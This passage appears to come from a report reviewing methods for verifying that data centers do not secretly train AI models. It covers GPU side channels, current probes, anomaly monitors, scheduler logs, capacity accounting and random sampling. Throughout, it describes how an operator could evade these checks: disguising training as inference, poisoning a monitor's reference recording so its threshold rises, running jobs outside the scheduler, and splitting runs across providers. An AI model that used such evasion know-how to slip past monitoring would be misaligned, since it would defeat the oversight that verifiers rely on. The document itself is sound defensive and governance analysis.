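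Another task tests the GPU's memory. The verifier fills 60 GB of it with random data and, at unpredictable times, sends a query that the GPU can answer only by reading scattered pieces of that data. If the operator has moved the data elsewhere to make room for a model, the GPU must fetch it over a slower connection, which added more than 350 milliseconds on an H100. When Monfared and colleagues loaded a model with 72 billion weights, it did not fit beside the random data, and the answers slowed down visibly.

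The delays show that something else was using the GPU, but not what it was. The language models in these experiments were all running inference, so the results don't show whether training would produce a different delay. Under an agreement that permits inference, the operator could blame any delay on its chat service. The method is better suited to a GPU that the operator has declared idle, because then any heavy use contradicts the declaration.

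It isn't ready even for that purpose. Monfared and colleagues did not set a threshold for a suspicious delay, so they have no rates for false alarms or missed cases. They also say that the tests do not prove correct execution. The tests can identify the type of GPU from small rounding differences in its arithmetic, but not the individual GPU, so a spare of the same type might run them in place of one that is training. The tests that load the processing units have to run continuously, which uses power and slows legitimate work. The memory test hardly slows the GPU but takes up most of the memory of an 80 GB H100.

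### A current probe that belongs to the verifier

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested a sensor that belongs to the verifier, a coil clamped around the power cables of a single H200 GPU. The coil picks up the magnetic field of the current in the cables, so the reading doesn't pass through the operator's software. An operator that cannot touch the coil can change the reading only by changing what the GPU does.

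Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 930 ordinary traces, each five seconds long with about ten million samples per second. The traces cover 17 open AI models, each running inference and three kinds of training, as well as 25 loads unrelated to AI. A random forest sorted them into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. Always guessing the most common class would have been right 55% of the time. Most of the useful information was in the slower changes in current. When they kept only one sample in 256, accuracy was still about 95%, so a verifier might be able to use a much cheaper sensor.

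They then disguised training as inference, as an operator might, and recorded 680 traces using four strategies. They tested the classifier on each strategy after fitting it with examples of the other three, and it caught at least 99% of the traces for three of the four. The hardest to detect was a form of dilution, which hides small updates among a large amount of inference. To catch it, they added a rule that checks for the dip in current during a weight update and can override the classifier. The table gives detection rates for this form of dilution, with 95% intervals across the 17 models.

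| What the classifier had seen | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traces only | 30–74% | 90–100% |
| Ordinary traces and the other three disguises | 48–88% | 98–100% |
| This disguise too, but not the AI model under test | 86–100% | 100% |

The rule is a large improvement, but Gargiulo and Kulp designed it to catch this particular disguise, after seeing how the disguise worked. The classifier's results without the rule are therefore a better guide to how a verifier would do against a new disguise of similar quality. The rule may still work against other disguises that leave the dip in place, because it relies on a physical feature of training.

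The disguises slowed training by 28–69% on the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp report the cost. A run that would normally take 30 days would take

30 ÷ (1 − 0.28) ≈ 42 days

30 ÷ (1 − 0.69) ≈ 97 days.

The longer run gives the verifier more chances to detect the training. It is also a serious drawback for a company racing its competitors, but a government that wanted to train one model in secret might accept it. The disguise that is hardest to detect further limits what the training can do, because it allows only a small fraction of the model's weights to change.

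In all of the inference traces, the model processed text without generating any. This made inference as similar to training as possible, so it was a demanding test of the classifier. But the traces left out the word-by-word generation that takes up much of a real chat service's time.

Gargiulo and Kulp expect that a verifier using a probe would need physical access and probably a continuous presence on site. The probe would need protection against tampering, and someone would have to make sure it stayed on the right cable. An operator also has a legitimate reason to object, since other researchers have used physical signals from GPUs to recover the design and weights of AI models.

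### A monitor that has seen only permitted work

Both classifiers learn from examples of training and disguised training, so the verifier has to guess what a dishonest operator might try. Scher and Thiergart described an alternative in which the verifier records the permitted workloads and later looks for departures from them. Tom Kimpson tested this idea in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, using a current probe on one H200 and a language model with 168 million weights.

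The operator declares three kinds of activity: generating text, reading prompts and idling. The verifier records the current during each and fits a model only to these recordings. The model scores each five-second window of current by how much it differs from the declared work. The verifier then uses a second set of recordings of declared work to choose a threshold that 5% of their windows exceed. Later, any window above the threshold counts as suspicious, and three suspicious windows among any five consecutive windows raise an alarm. We call the two sets of recordings together the reference.

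Kimpson tested five classes of disguise, including running training alongside inference on the same GPU. Although the model was fitted without data from training workloads, it flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training. When run continuously, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden between stretches of inference, typically within three seconds. The shortest episodes lasted about five seconds.

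These results look better than those of the classifiers, but the tests were easier in one respect, since they omitted the form of dilution that caused the most trouble in both earlier studies. Kimpson also did not adapt the disguises to the monitor. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for all but about half an hour of that time. It raised no alarm during the half hour of inference, which is too short a period to rule out a rate of several false alarms per hour.

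The main advantage appears when a classifier is applied to kinds of work it was not trained on. Kimpson used the published traces to fit two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier and applied them to the new recordings. The version trained on disguised workloads labelled every window of prompt reading "training", although prompt reading was permitted. The version trained without them labelled most of those windows correctly but missed one hidden training run completely. The verifier could not have predicted either error from the way the classifiers were built.

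An alarm from the monitor means only that the GPU did something outside the declaration. When the GPU ran programs unrelated to AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. It also flagged a run that performed the steps of training but discarded every update. The method therefore suits an agreement under which operators must declare every kind of work. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads inspectors to ask questions and may have an innocent cause.

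### Training during the reference recording

The monitor's standard for permitted work comes entirely from the reference recording, and the operator runs the work that is recorded. If the operator trains a model during the recording, the monitor can end up treating training as permitted.

The threshold is particularly easy to corrupt. The verifier sets it so that the highest-scoring 5% of windows lie above it. Training windows score higher than almost all declared work, so if they make up 5% of the recording, they fill that top 5% and push the threshold up into their own range. Kimpson added 18 windows of training, about a minute and a half, to 340 windows of declared work, for a recording of about half an hour. The monitor had previously flagged every window of the hidden run that most resembled declared work, but after this change it flagged none of them.

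The verifier would have no warning, because a higher threshold causes fewer false alarms. Kimpson calls this a silent failure and contrasts it with a loud one, which the verifier would notice because the monitor keeps raising alarms during permitted work. For example, when idling was missing from both parts of the reference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the GPU was idle.

An inspector could cause a silent failure by accidentally leaving out one recording. In another test, the recordings used to fit the model contained only text generation, while those used to set the threshold contained both text generation and idling. Because the model had not been fitted to idling, it gave idling high scores, which raised the threshold. The monitor then missed all 188 hidden episodes and raised no alarm during declared work.

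The operator can mislabel the reference recording, just as it can mislabel a job. The probe records the current correctly, but the verifier has only the operator's word that the GPU was running inference at the time. A false label on the reference can affect every later check, not just one log entry. Kimpson points out that nuclear inspectors face a similar problem when they check warheads against a template, because they first have to establish that the template came from a genuine warhead.

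Kimpson recommends that the verifier witness the recording and make sure that the operator cannot train during it. The verifier could use attestation to check that the machine runs only a reviewed program that cannot update weights. The attestation would have to cover the whole GPU so that no second program could run beside it. This would be too restrictive for every job in a data center, but it may be feasible for a few hours of recording. After the recording, the operator would have to keep using software that draws current in a similar way, or the monitor would raise constant alarms.

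One recording session would not be enough, however. In a rough check, references recorded in a few minutes on one day flagged 29% of the text generation windows from other days, even though the GPU and the model were the same. A real operator would also serve many models under changing demand and would need a new recording for each new workload. Each recording would give the operator another opportunity to cheat. Baker and colleagues have suggested that verifiers record the permitted work on their own GPUs, without the operator's involvement. Those recordings would then have to be valid for the operator's GPUs, and the variation between days suggests that this could be difficult.

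The verifier can also test the monitor by running known training on the GPU and checking that the monitor flags it. This test would have exposed the inspector's mistake, because that monitor flagged only 0.17% of plain training, but it would have missed the corrupted threshold. With the 18 added windows, the monitor still flagged more than 99% of plain training while missing the hidden run. A useful test therefore has to resemble the training that the operator would hide, so the verifier again has to guess how the operator might disguise training, which the method was supposed to avoid.

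### False alarms when training is rare

A classifier with a low error rate can still produce mostly false alarms if hidden training is rare. Suppose a verifier uses Rahman and Tajdari's classifier on trustworthy readings and examines 100,000 half-minute windows, of which 1% contain training. With their detection rate of 98.9% and false-alarm rate of 3.06%, the expected numbers are

training windows flagged: 1,000 × 0.989 = 989

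other windows flagged: 99,000 × 0.0306 ≈ 3,029

share of alarms that are correct: 989 ÷ (989 + 3,029) ≈ 25%.

Three out of four alarms would be false. If the operator used a disguise that the classifier caught only 43% of the time, about 88% would be false. A cluster of 4,096 GPUs produces 100,000 such windows in about 12 minutes, so inspectors could not investigate every alarm.

The 1% is an assumption, and there is little basis for a better figure. The *TRACE artifact*, a public collection of code and results from a study of data center monitoring, contains 20,284 constructed cases. According to its documentation, these cases provide no base rate, and agreement with the expected answers shows consistency, not detection.

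The verifier can raise the classifier's threshold to reduce false alarms, but it will then miss more training. It can also wait for several alarms in a row. If errors in different windows were independent, the chance of three consecutive false alarms would be 0.0306³, or about 1 in 35,000. But errors tend to repeat, because a permitted job that resembles training in one window will probably still resemble it in the next. One version of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier misclassified prompt reading as training in every window, so longer observation would only have made the verifier more confident in the mistake.

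Even so, a verifier should judge whole runs rather than single windows, since a large training run lasts for weeks. Suppose its test has a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and it starts a new test every day at each of 100 data centers. That makes 36,500 tests and about 37 false alarms a year, which a team of inspectors could follow up. The inspectors would still need other evidence to settle each case, such as the operator's records or access to the machines.

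### From one GPU to a cluster

The 30-day job in the earlier example ran on 4,096 GPUs in 512 machines. None of the four studies tested anything close to that size.

| Study | Largest setup | Recorded data |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | One machine with 8 GPUs | About 117 GPU-hours |
| Monfared and colleagues | One GPU | Response times, with inference as the only competing AI work |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One GPU | 1,610 five-second traces, about 2.2 hours in total |
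| *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* | One GPU | 23.4 hours, using a model with 168 million weights |

Large training runs may be easier to detect in some ways. GPUs that train one model together all compute and then exchange gradients at the same time, so their power use rises and falls in step, about once a second. This rhythm is faint on a single GPU. Rahman and Tajdari caught at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over several GPUs, a higher rate than for many disguises on one GPU. But they tested at most eight GPUs, connected within one machine, and they acknowledge that larger clusters use different connections.

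In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the rhythm in the power use of a whole data center. Their method tracks the rhythm as it speeds up and slows down, using a single power meter that takes at least two readings per second. When the operator made no effort to hide training, the method detected at least 96% of training runs in five-minute windows, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best disguise they found hid training in up to 73% of windows, but when they watched each run for a full day, they still caught 87% of the runs that used it, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In tests with a small model, the disguise required 93% more computation to reach the same result.

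These figures come from simulated power readings, because Kimpson and colleagues had no recordings from a real data center. They based the training part of the simulation on published data but constructed the inference part themselves, so real inference might cause more false alarms than the simulation suggests. Real recordings are hard to obtain. The project behind the *TRACE artifact* monitored a real cluster, but its raw readings remain private because the operator agreed to the study but not to publishing the readings.

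Other loads can have a similar rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues mention inference on large batches of stored requests and the GPUs' own power management. Batteries between the GPUs and the meter could smooth out the rhythm. An operator may have a legitimate reason to install them, because the power swings of a large training run can strain the grid. The verifier could respond by moving its meter between the batteries and the GPUs.

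Physical readings also cannot distinguish reinforcement learning rollouts from other inference. In the earlier example, a probe on any of the roughly 3,150 GPUs that generated text would correctly detect inference, even though all of them were part of a training run.

If the verifier can afford only a limited number of probes, it has to decide where to put them. Suppose an operator secretly trains on 41 of the 4,096 GPUs, about 1%, and the verifier places 100 probes at random. The chance that none of them is on a training GPU is about

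(1 − 100/4,096)⁴¹ ≈ 36%.

This calculation assumes that the operator doesn't know where the probes are. A coil around a power cable is easy to see, so the operator's staff could run the training on GPUs whose power cables don't have one.

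## Work that never reaches the scheduler

An operator that trains in secret on 41 GPUs doesn't need a false label if it can keep the work out of the log. A log is complete if it omits no relevant work. Attestation can show that the scheduler recorded every job it received, and the chain of hashes can show that nobody has removed an entry, but neither shows that the log is complete, because the operator may have run jobs without submitting them to the scheduler.

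A program started without the scheduler may leave the logger's input unchanged, so the log can be identical to one from a month in which the program never ran. Even a complete and accurate record of submitted jobs therefore can't show that no other job ran.

### Machines listed as missing or broken

Slurm assigns jobs only to machines in its configuration. If an operator owns 11,000 GPUs and registers only 10,000, the other 1,000 never appear in Slurm's accounting records.

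Slurm can also report a registered machine as out of use while it is running work. Ubuntu's copy of the manual for *sreport*, Slurm's reporting command, describes a report that divides a cluster's time into five categories: allocated, down, planned down, idle and planned. According to ManKier's copy, planned down covers switched-off machines and most maintenance. Planned means that a machine stood empty while queued jobs were unable to start. None of the categories is for work that Slurm didn't start. If an administrator marks a machine as down and trains a model on it, the report shows down time.

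The report also leaves out one kind of reservation, which administrators can create without waiting for running jobs to finish. A logger should therefore sign every reservation and every change in a machine's status, not just the monthly totals. The verifier would then at least have a list of supposedly broken machines to inspect.

### Programs started by hand

An administrator can usually log in to a machine directly and start a program without submitting a job. Slurm may list the machine as idle, or as allocated to a job that is doing very little. An operator could also run a second scheduler on the same machines and show the verifier only the first one's log.

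Approved system software could prevent this by refusing to start any GPU program that lacks a job number. But the operator could mark a machine as down and restart it with different software. The machine would then stop sending attestations, as a broken machine would.

Other evidence doesn't depend on the scheduler. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that the verifier record hashes of all traffic in and out of a data center, which the operator would later have to match to declared work. Kimpson and colleagues tested, in simulation, a search for training rhythms in a building's power use, which also requires no job record. Baker and colleagues point out that the staff who manage a cluster may know about undeclared work and could report it, although an operator could restrict that knowledge to a few loyal employees.

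### Work split across providers

Even a complete log covers only one operator's machines. Ansari identifies the same limit in cloud providers' records, which are not combined across providers and omit computers that companies run on their own premises.

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) examines customers who exploit this limit. The paper compares this to splitting a large bank transfer into small ones to avoid a reporting rule. A customer could train a model partway with one provider, save the weights and continue with another. The customer could also train at several providers at once and exchange updates between them, or disguise training as a chat service by adding fake internet traffic.

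Seferis and Fist argue that cloud providers can detect all of this. They assume that fewer than ten providers can host the largest training runs, and that these providers check customers' identities and report large workloads to each other or a central body. For each workload, the provider measures the total number of operations, the operations per second and the bandwidth between machines, and compares each with a threshold. A workload counts as training if it exceeds all three thresholds and as potentially training if it exceeds one or two. It counts as non-training if it is below all three and the customer hasn't declared it as training.

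A second algorithm adds up each customer's flagged workloads that ran one after another, as well as those that ran simultaneously and exchanged a lot of data. If the total is above the legal limit, or the combined speed is too high, somebody investigates. For a limit of 10²⁶ operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of 10²⁴ for a single workload. A customer who wanted to exceed the limit would need more than 100 pieces to keep each one below that threshold, and the provider would still flag any piece that ran fast enough or used fast enough connections.

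Seferis and Fist argue mainly that a disguise can only add activity. Fake traffic can make training look more like a chat service, but it can't reduce the operations or data exchanges that the training needs. This is persuasive if an honest provider takes the measurements, but a provider that is itself the operator under suspicion can report lower figures. They also support their method by reasoning through scenarios rather than testing it on real workloads.

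The method depends heavily on classifying each workload correctly, because the second algorithm skips everything the first one filtered out. A single server with eight GPUs, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, would need about ten years to reach 10²⁴ operations. It also needs no fast connection to other servers, so its workload would probably count as non-training. About 3,600 such servers could together perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days.

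For this to produce one model, the servers would have to train together while exchanging very little data. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method fails only for such training. The experiments they cite reduced communication about 500-fold, but only for models with up to a billion weights on four servers of eight GPUs each. They expect training the largest models would still produce detectable traffic.

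The second algorithm also works customer by customer, so identity checks would have to reveal that several shell companies belonged to the same developer. Scher and Thiergart, who are more cautious about splitting, expect that a ban on large training runs would push violators toward many scattered sites, and that a verifier might have to monitor data centers with only hundreds or a few thousand AI chips.

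### The capacity balance

Compute accounting, introduced earlier, relies on the fact that a GPU can't work more than 24 hours a day:

GPUs × hours = logged use + idle time + maintenance + undeclared use

As calculated earlier, a data center with 10,000 GPUs has 7.2 million GPU-hours in a 30-day month. If the signed job records add up to 6.5 million, the remainder is

7.2 million − 6.5 million = 700,000 GPU-hours

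700,000 ÷ 720 ≈ 972 GPUs running all month

700,000 × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁴ operations.

In one month, the remainder could thus reach the strict training limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty.

The operator might explain that 400,000 of these hours were idle and 300,000 went to maintenance, which would leave no undeclared use. The equation would balance with these figures even if the 972 GPUs had been training a model. The verifier can calculate undeclared use only by subtraction, so a false figure for any other term can hide it.

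| Term | Where the log gets it | How a false figure hides work | Evidence from outside the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of GPUs | The operator's configuration | Some GPUs are missing from it | Inspectors count the chips |
| Logged use | Job records | Jobs appear larger than they were | An independent estimate of what each job needed |
| Idle time | Hours without an assigned job | Busy GPUs appear idle | Power meters on the servers |
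| Maintenance | Status set by administrators | Working machines appear broken | Power meters and inspections |

An undercount of the chips is especially damaging because the missing chips' GPU-hours don't appear in the remainder or anywhere else in the balance. The 1,000 unregistered GPUs in the earlier example would supply 720,000 GPU-hours a month, slightly more than the whole remainder here. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. For this balance, the cameras would also have to detect new chips coming in. Baker and colleagues add that inspectors could check a building's design for hidden rooms and look for hidden power cables and unmetered generators.

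Idle time is easier to check. Baker and colleagues suggest putting an electricity meter on each server's power supply. Kimpson and colleagues found that an idle A100, an older NVIDIA data center GPU rated for up to 400 watts, drew 63–96 watts. The electrical current monitor in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* could also raise an alarm if a supposedly idle GPU started working.

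### Hidden work on a busy GPU

The verifier has to work out whether a GPU running a declared job is doing anything else. Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much hidden work an energy meter could miss, assuming that the meter was accurate and that the verifier had confirmed the declared work and its number format.

The energy an operation uses isn't fixed. On the A100, an operation on 16-bit numbers used between 1.10 and 2.19 trillionths of a joule, depending largely on which numbers the GPU was multiplying. Multiplying zeros takes less energy. The verifier has to allow for the high end of this range, so an operator whose declared work needs less energy can use the difference for hidden work.

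Let h be the share of the GPU's capacity that the declared work uses. The hidden work, as a share of the same capacity, can be at most the smaller of two limits:

β(h) = min[2.14h + 0.26, 2(1 − h)]

The energy limit, 2.14h + 0.26, rises with h because more declared work can hide more undeclared work. The time limit, 2(1 − h), falls because the GPU has less time left. The factor is 2 because the hidden work could use 8-bit numbers, which an A100 can process twice as fast. The limits meet at h ≈ 0.42, where β ≈ 1.16, so in the worst case the meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the most the GPU could have done in the declared format.

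This worst case is too pessimistic, because it assumes hidden work uses only as much energy as multiplying by zero, which is useless computation, and real schedules may never reach all the extremes at once. Even so, in one test, Kimpson and colleagues added hidden operations worth 41% of the GPU's capacity without using more energy than a run of the declared work alone.

The bound falls to 5.9% if the verifier can re-run the declared work at a known clock speed and make further assumptions about the GPU's background power use and the kind of work being hidden. Re-running the work hardly helps if the verifier can't observe the clock speed, and Kimpson and colleagues say no method for observing it is ready to deploy. Their figures are for individual A100s, and they give no formula for a cluster. As a rough illustration, 5.9% of a 10,000-GPU cluster's capacity is the full capacity of 590 GPUs.

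### Declared jobs that are too large

An operator can also hide work by overstating how much computing its declared jobs needed. If a job holds 512 GPUs but needs only 400, the log still counts all 512, so the other 112 do not appear as unaccounted for in the balance.

Some overstatement is accidental. SchedMD warns that recorded use can exceed actual use if a site lets jobs share resources under certain settings. Slurm may then report more allocated time than the cluster could have supplied. This double counting makes the remainder look smaller than it is.

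Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier disregard the logged hours and estimate how many the work should have taken:

GPU-hours explained = operations the job needed ÷ operations an efficient GPU performs per hour

For example, the log might list 2 million GPU-hours for a training job that needed 2.16 × 10²⁴ operations. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a GPU performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations per hour, so the job should have taken 1.5 million GPU-hours. The other 500,000 are unexplained, which raises the total remainder from 700,000 to 1.2 million.

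The operator may have used those hours for secret training, or its engineers may have written slow software that achieved only 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. A verifier will suspect honest operators if it assumes too high a speed, and an efficient operator can hide work if it assumes too low a speed. Baker and colleagues recommend assuming the best speed achievable in practice and offering slower operators technical help to reach it.

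The claimed number of operations can also be false. A chat service might receive the same question 1,000 times, compute the answer once, and claim to have computed it every time. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier look for duplicates and allow only a few, because an efficient service would store and reuse its answers.

An operator could also predict a large model's answers with a method that uses less compute, then claim to have run the large model. To counter this, the verifier could demand the large model's intermediate results, which the other method would not normally produce.

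Baker and colleagues consider padded code the most difficult form of inflation to counter. The declared program contains calculations that don't affect its result, and the operator skips them when running it. The verifier could search for such calculations with a compiler or an AI model that reads code. It could also check whether the trained model performs as well as expected for the claimed amount of computing.

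An operator can inflate its claimed operations in a similar way during ordinary training. Training software often discards intermediate results to save memory and recalculates them during the backward pass. Repeating the entire forward pass raises the total from six operations per weight per token to eight. An operator that claims to do this but stores the results instead can use a quarter of the claimed operations for something else. The verifier could cap the number of repeated operations, but Baker and colleagues warn that banning them would make training substantially less efficient.

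Scher and Thiergart describe a physical restriction that avoids the problem of inflated jobs. Engineers could connect 128 GPUs to each other with fast links but give the group only a slow link to the outside, fast enough for text but too slow for gradients. The group could then serve a chat model but couldn't efficiently join a larger training run, whatever its job records contained. Better methods of training over slow connections would weaken this restriction.

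### How small the remainder has to be

A remainder is small enough if the operator couldn't use it to break the rule, even by saving progress and continuing for many months. How small that is depends mainly on the limit. In the table, the operator is assumed to accumulate work for a year at the same speed as before, and undeclared work may use only half the limit, which is the safety margin that Baker and colleagues suggest.

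| Training limit | Largest acceptable remainder per month | Share of the 10,000-GPU data center |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | About 29,000 GPU-hours | 0.4% |
| 10²⁶ operations | About 2.9 million GPU-hours | 40% |

The remainder of 700,000 GPU-hours would reach the lower limit in a month but take more than eight years to reach the higher one. Seferis and Fist consider a delay of three years or more effectively safe, because the most advanced models would be well ahead by then.

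However, ten data centers with the same remainder could together reach 10²⁶ operations in about ten months. The verifier therefore has to add up the remainders of all sites that might cooperate. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that better training methods cut the computing needed for a given level of capability by about two-thirds each year. If the limit is meant to restrict capability, the acceptable remainder also has to fall at that rate.

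Under the lower limit, even an honest operator would struggle to keep the remainder small enough. An allowance of 0.4% is less than three hours per GPU per month, and repairs and gaps between jobs could easily take longer. The verifier would need direct evidence that the unused GPUs were idle, for instance meter readings showing that their power had been cut. Slow outside links would not be enough, because a group of 128 GPUs could reach 10²⁴ operations by itself in about seven and a half months.

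## Using the log as a commitment and checking samples

A signed log stops the operator from later changing the label "inference" on job 48213, though it can't show that the label is true. If the verifier decides which jobs to investigate only after receiving the log, the operator has to choose all its labels before it knows which ones the verifier will check. An operator that could still edit its records would correct the entries the verifier asked about and leave the other false ones alone.

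### Declarations in a mailbox

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, have worked in this order at plants that make uranium fuel for reactors. The plant's operator regularly records in a "mailbox" what it has received, produced and shipped, and can't change these declarations afterwards. Inspectors then arrive at random times, with little notice, and compare a sample of the fuel with the declarations. The operator must keep each item on site for an agreed period so that inspectors have a chance to measure it.

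The mailbox prevents the operator from adjusting its figures when the inspectors arrive, and the inspections check whether those figures are true. An attested log can serve as the mailbox for a data center, but the inspections are harder to copy. Fuel can stay in storage until someone measures it, whereas a computation is over once the job ends and its GPUs start other work.

The operator must therefore keep the model, inputs and outputs for the holding period so that the verifier can repeat part of the work. The log also needs hashes of this data. Otherwise, the operator could put together a suitable model and inputs after learning which job the verifier had picked.

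### A label that someone can disprove

A log entry labeled only "inference" is too vague to test by repeating the computation. A better entry for job 48213 would record hashes of the model weights the job used, the requests it ran them on, and the replies it returned. If the verifier runs the same model on the same requests and gets different replies, something in the signed entry is wrong. The operator can't respond by offering a different model or different requests.

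However, software signs the log, and a false entry may have come from a user. An agreement would have to make the operator responsible for every entry. Otherwise, the operator could blame each false entry on a careless employee.

Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their compute figures, perhaps every two weeks, through a channel with consequences for misreporting. They would start with the safety frameworks that companies publish under SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and then move to financial disclosures or to regulation with real penalties. They expect this to prompt a lot of internal checking, because the chief executive and board would want to be sure they weren't lying.

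They also argue that their basic procedure could not verify a slowdown if companies tried hard to evade it, and that further measures could limit the error to about 6%. In a data center with 10,000 GPUs, 6% is 600 GPUs, which could perform 10²⁴ operations in about seven weeks at the rate assumed earlier. Legal liability would deter a state less, because a state can decide not to prosecute its own companies.

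### How many records to check

Suppose a share p of the records in a log is false, and the verifier picks one at random. The chance of picking a true one is 1 − p. If the verifier picks k records independently, the chance that all of them are true is (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of picking at least one false record is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, by Naci Cankaya, Jakub Kryś and colleagues, gives the example of 3,200 checks on a log in which 0.1% of the records are false:

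P = 1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.041 ≈ 96%.

The formula does not include the length of the log, so the verifier needs 3,200 checks whether the log has ten million records or ten billion. This makes sampling attractive for large data centers. The table gives figures from *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working paper by Cankaya. The last column applies when the verifier finds no false records.

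| Records checked | Chance of a hit if 1% are false | Chance of a hit if 0.1% are false | Share of false records ruled out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% | Above 2.95% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% | Above 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% | Above 0.30% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95.0% | Above 0.10% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 99.995% | Above 0.03% |

The verifier has to decide what counts as one record. Suppose a log lists 1,000 jobs, and only job 48213 has a false label. If the verifier picks 100 jobs at random, it has a 10% chance of including that one. But job 48213 used 512 GPUs for six days, or 73,728 GPU-hours, which is about 1% of the GPU-hours available in a 10,000-GPU data center in a month. If the verifier instead picks 300 GPU-hours at random and checks what the GPU was doing in each, it has a 95% chance of sampling the job at least once. Dean and Larsen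 apply the same principle when they suggest that companies describe about 30 randomly chosen projects in each disclosure, with larger projects more likely to be chosen.

The verifier can then calculate the number of checks from the limit in the agreement. For a training limit of 10²⁴ operations, the largest acceptable amount of undeclared work in the earlier example was 0.4% of the data center's GPU-hours. To rule out mislabeled work on that scale with 95% confidence, the verifier would need about 750 checks a month. Even if each check repeated a full GPU-hour of work, the checks would use only 0.01% of the data center's capacity.

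The verifier must also choose the sample after the operator has committed to the log. Suppose the two sides instead let the hash of the finished log determine which records to check. If 0.1% of the records are false, a sample of 3,200 has a 4% chance of missing them all. The operator could change a harmless comment, compute the new hash and look at the new sample, and after about 25 attempts it would probably have a version of the log that passes.

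*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) addresses this problem in a system for proving single AI responses, where the random checks have to be derived from the proof itself because no verifier is present to choose them. The design keeps a dishonest provider's chance of success below one in a trillion even after 2⁶⁴ attempts. A treaty verifier that picks its own random numbers after receiving the log doesn't need as large a margin.

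The detection rate needed depends on what the operator stands to gain. Cankaya uses a model from cryptography in which an adversary cheats only if it expects to stay hidden. Such an adversary is deterred when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. If the operator would lose twice as much by getting caught as it hopes to gain, a detection rate above 50% is enough. A government that expected a decisive military advantage from one secret model might accept a much higher chance of detection, and it might not care about getting caught once the model was finished.

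### When more samples do not help

The formula applies only if the false record is in the set the verifier samples. Work that bypassed the scheduler has no record, so no amount of sampling the log will find it. Lui therefore lists repeated computation alongside measures to account for undeclared work.

It also assumes that every check on a false record exposes it. If a check does so only with probability d, the formula becomes

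P = 1 − (1 − pd)ᵏ.

With 3,200 checks and 0.1% false records, the detection rate P is 96% if a check always exposes a false record (d = 1), 80% if it does so half the time (d = 0.5), and 3% if d = 0.01. If the verifier only asks the operator for a written explanation of the job, a careful liar will always have one ready, so d and P are both zero for any number of samples.

Comparing a log entry with other records the operator wrote also does little to confirm the entry's label. The user's project plan, the invoice and the job's comment may all contain the word "inference" because the same person made them up. A challenge has to produce evidence the operator could not have invented to fit the label, such as a result the verifier can recompute or a record the verifier made at the time.

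### Snapshots of the weights

*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) describes an early scheme of this kind for checking compliance with rules on large training runs. Each AI chip would occasionally save a hash of the weights in its memory. Inspectors would later collect the hashes from a random sample of chips. The developer would then have to explain those hashes by producing a training transcript, which contains the training data, the settings, the program and a series of checkpoints (saved copies of the weights).

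The verifier can test a transcript without repeating the whole run. For example, it might load the checkpoint from step 4,000, perform the next 100 weight updates with the recorded data, and compare the result with the checkpoint from step 4,100. If the transcript is accurate, the two should be nearly identical. The verifier can pick these stretches of training at random, and the sampling formula then applies to them.

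Snapshots could also contradict the label on job 48213, because inference doesn't change the weights. If a chip's hashes changed every hour, the operator would have to explain why the weights of a chat model kept changing. But the snapshots must come at times the operator can't predict, or it could load the chat model shortly before each one.

This scheme works only if the chips take accurate snapshots. Cankaya advises the field to put little effort into developing chips that two rival states could both trust, partly because researchers have shown how to sabotage a chip during manufacture in a way that is nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope. The later proposals therefore collect their evidence outside the chips.

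### Taps on the cables

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues propose putting a network tap on every data cable that connects a cluster to the outside world. Each tap copies the traffic and computes a hash of each group of packets. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the traffic. The verifier can later pick any hash and demand the traffic it was computed from.

Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. A passive splitter, made of two fused strands of glass fiber, gives the operator a copy of everything the tap sends to the verifier, and the splitter can be inspected with just a microscope. The operator computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, so it can confirm that the tap isn't sending business secrets along with the hashes.

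The verifier can check the label "inference" against the record from the taps, which the operator did not write. If job 48213 served customers for six days, their requests and the replies must have passed through the tapped cables. The operator can't add six days of conversations afterwards, because the verifier already has the hashes of the traffic through those cables.

The verifier can also compare the amount of traffic with the job's capacity. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues assume 2,000 tokens per second for each GPU in a busy inference cluster. At that rate, 512 GPUs would produce about 530 billion tokens in six days. If the operator can show only 100 billion tokens of replies from the job, about four-fifths of its capacity is unexplained. The true rate depends heavily on the model, so the verifier would have to measure it by running the model. The verifier would then enter the unexplained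 part in the capacity balance.

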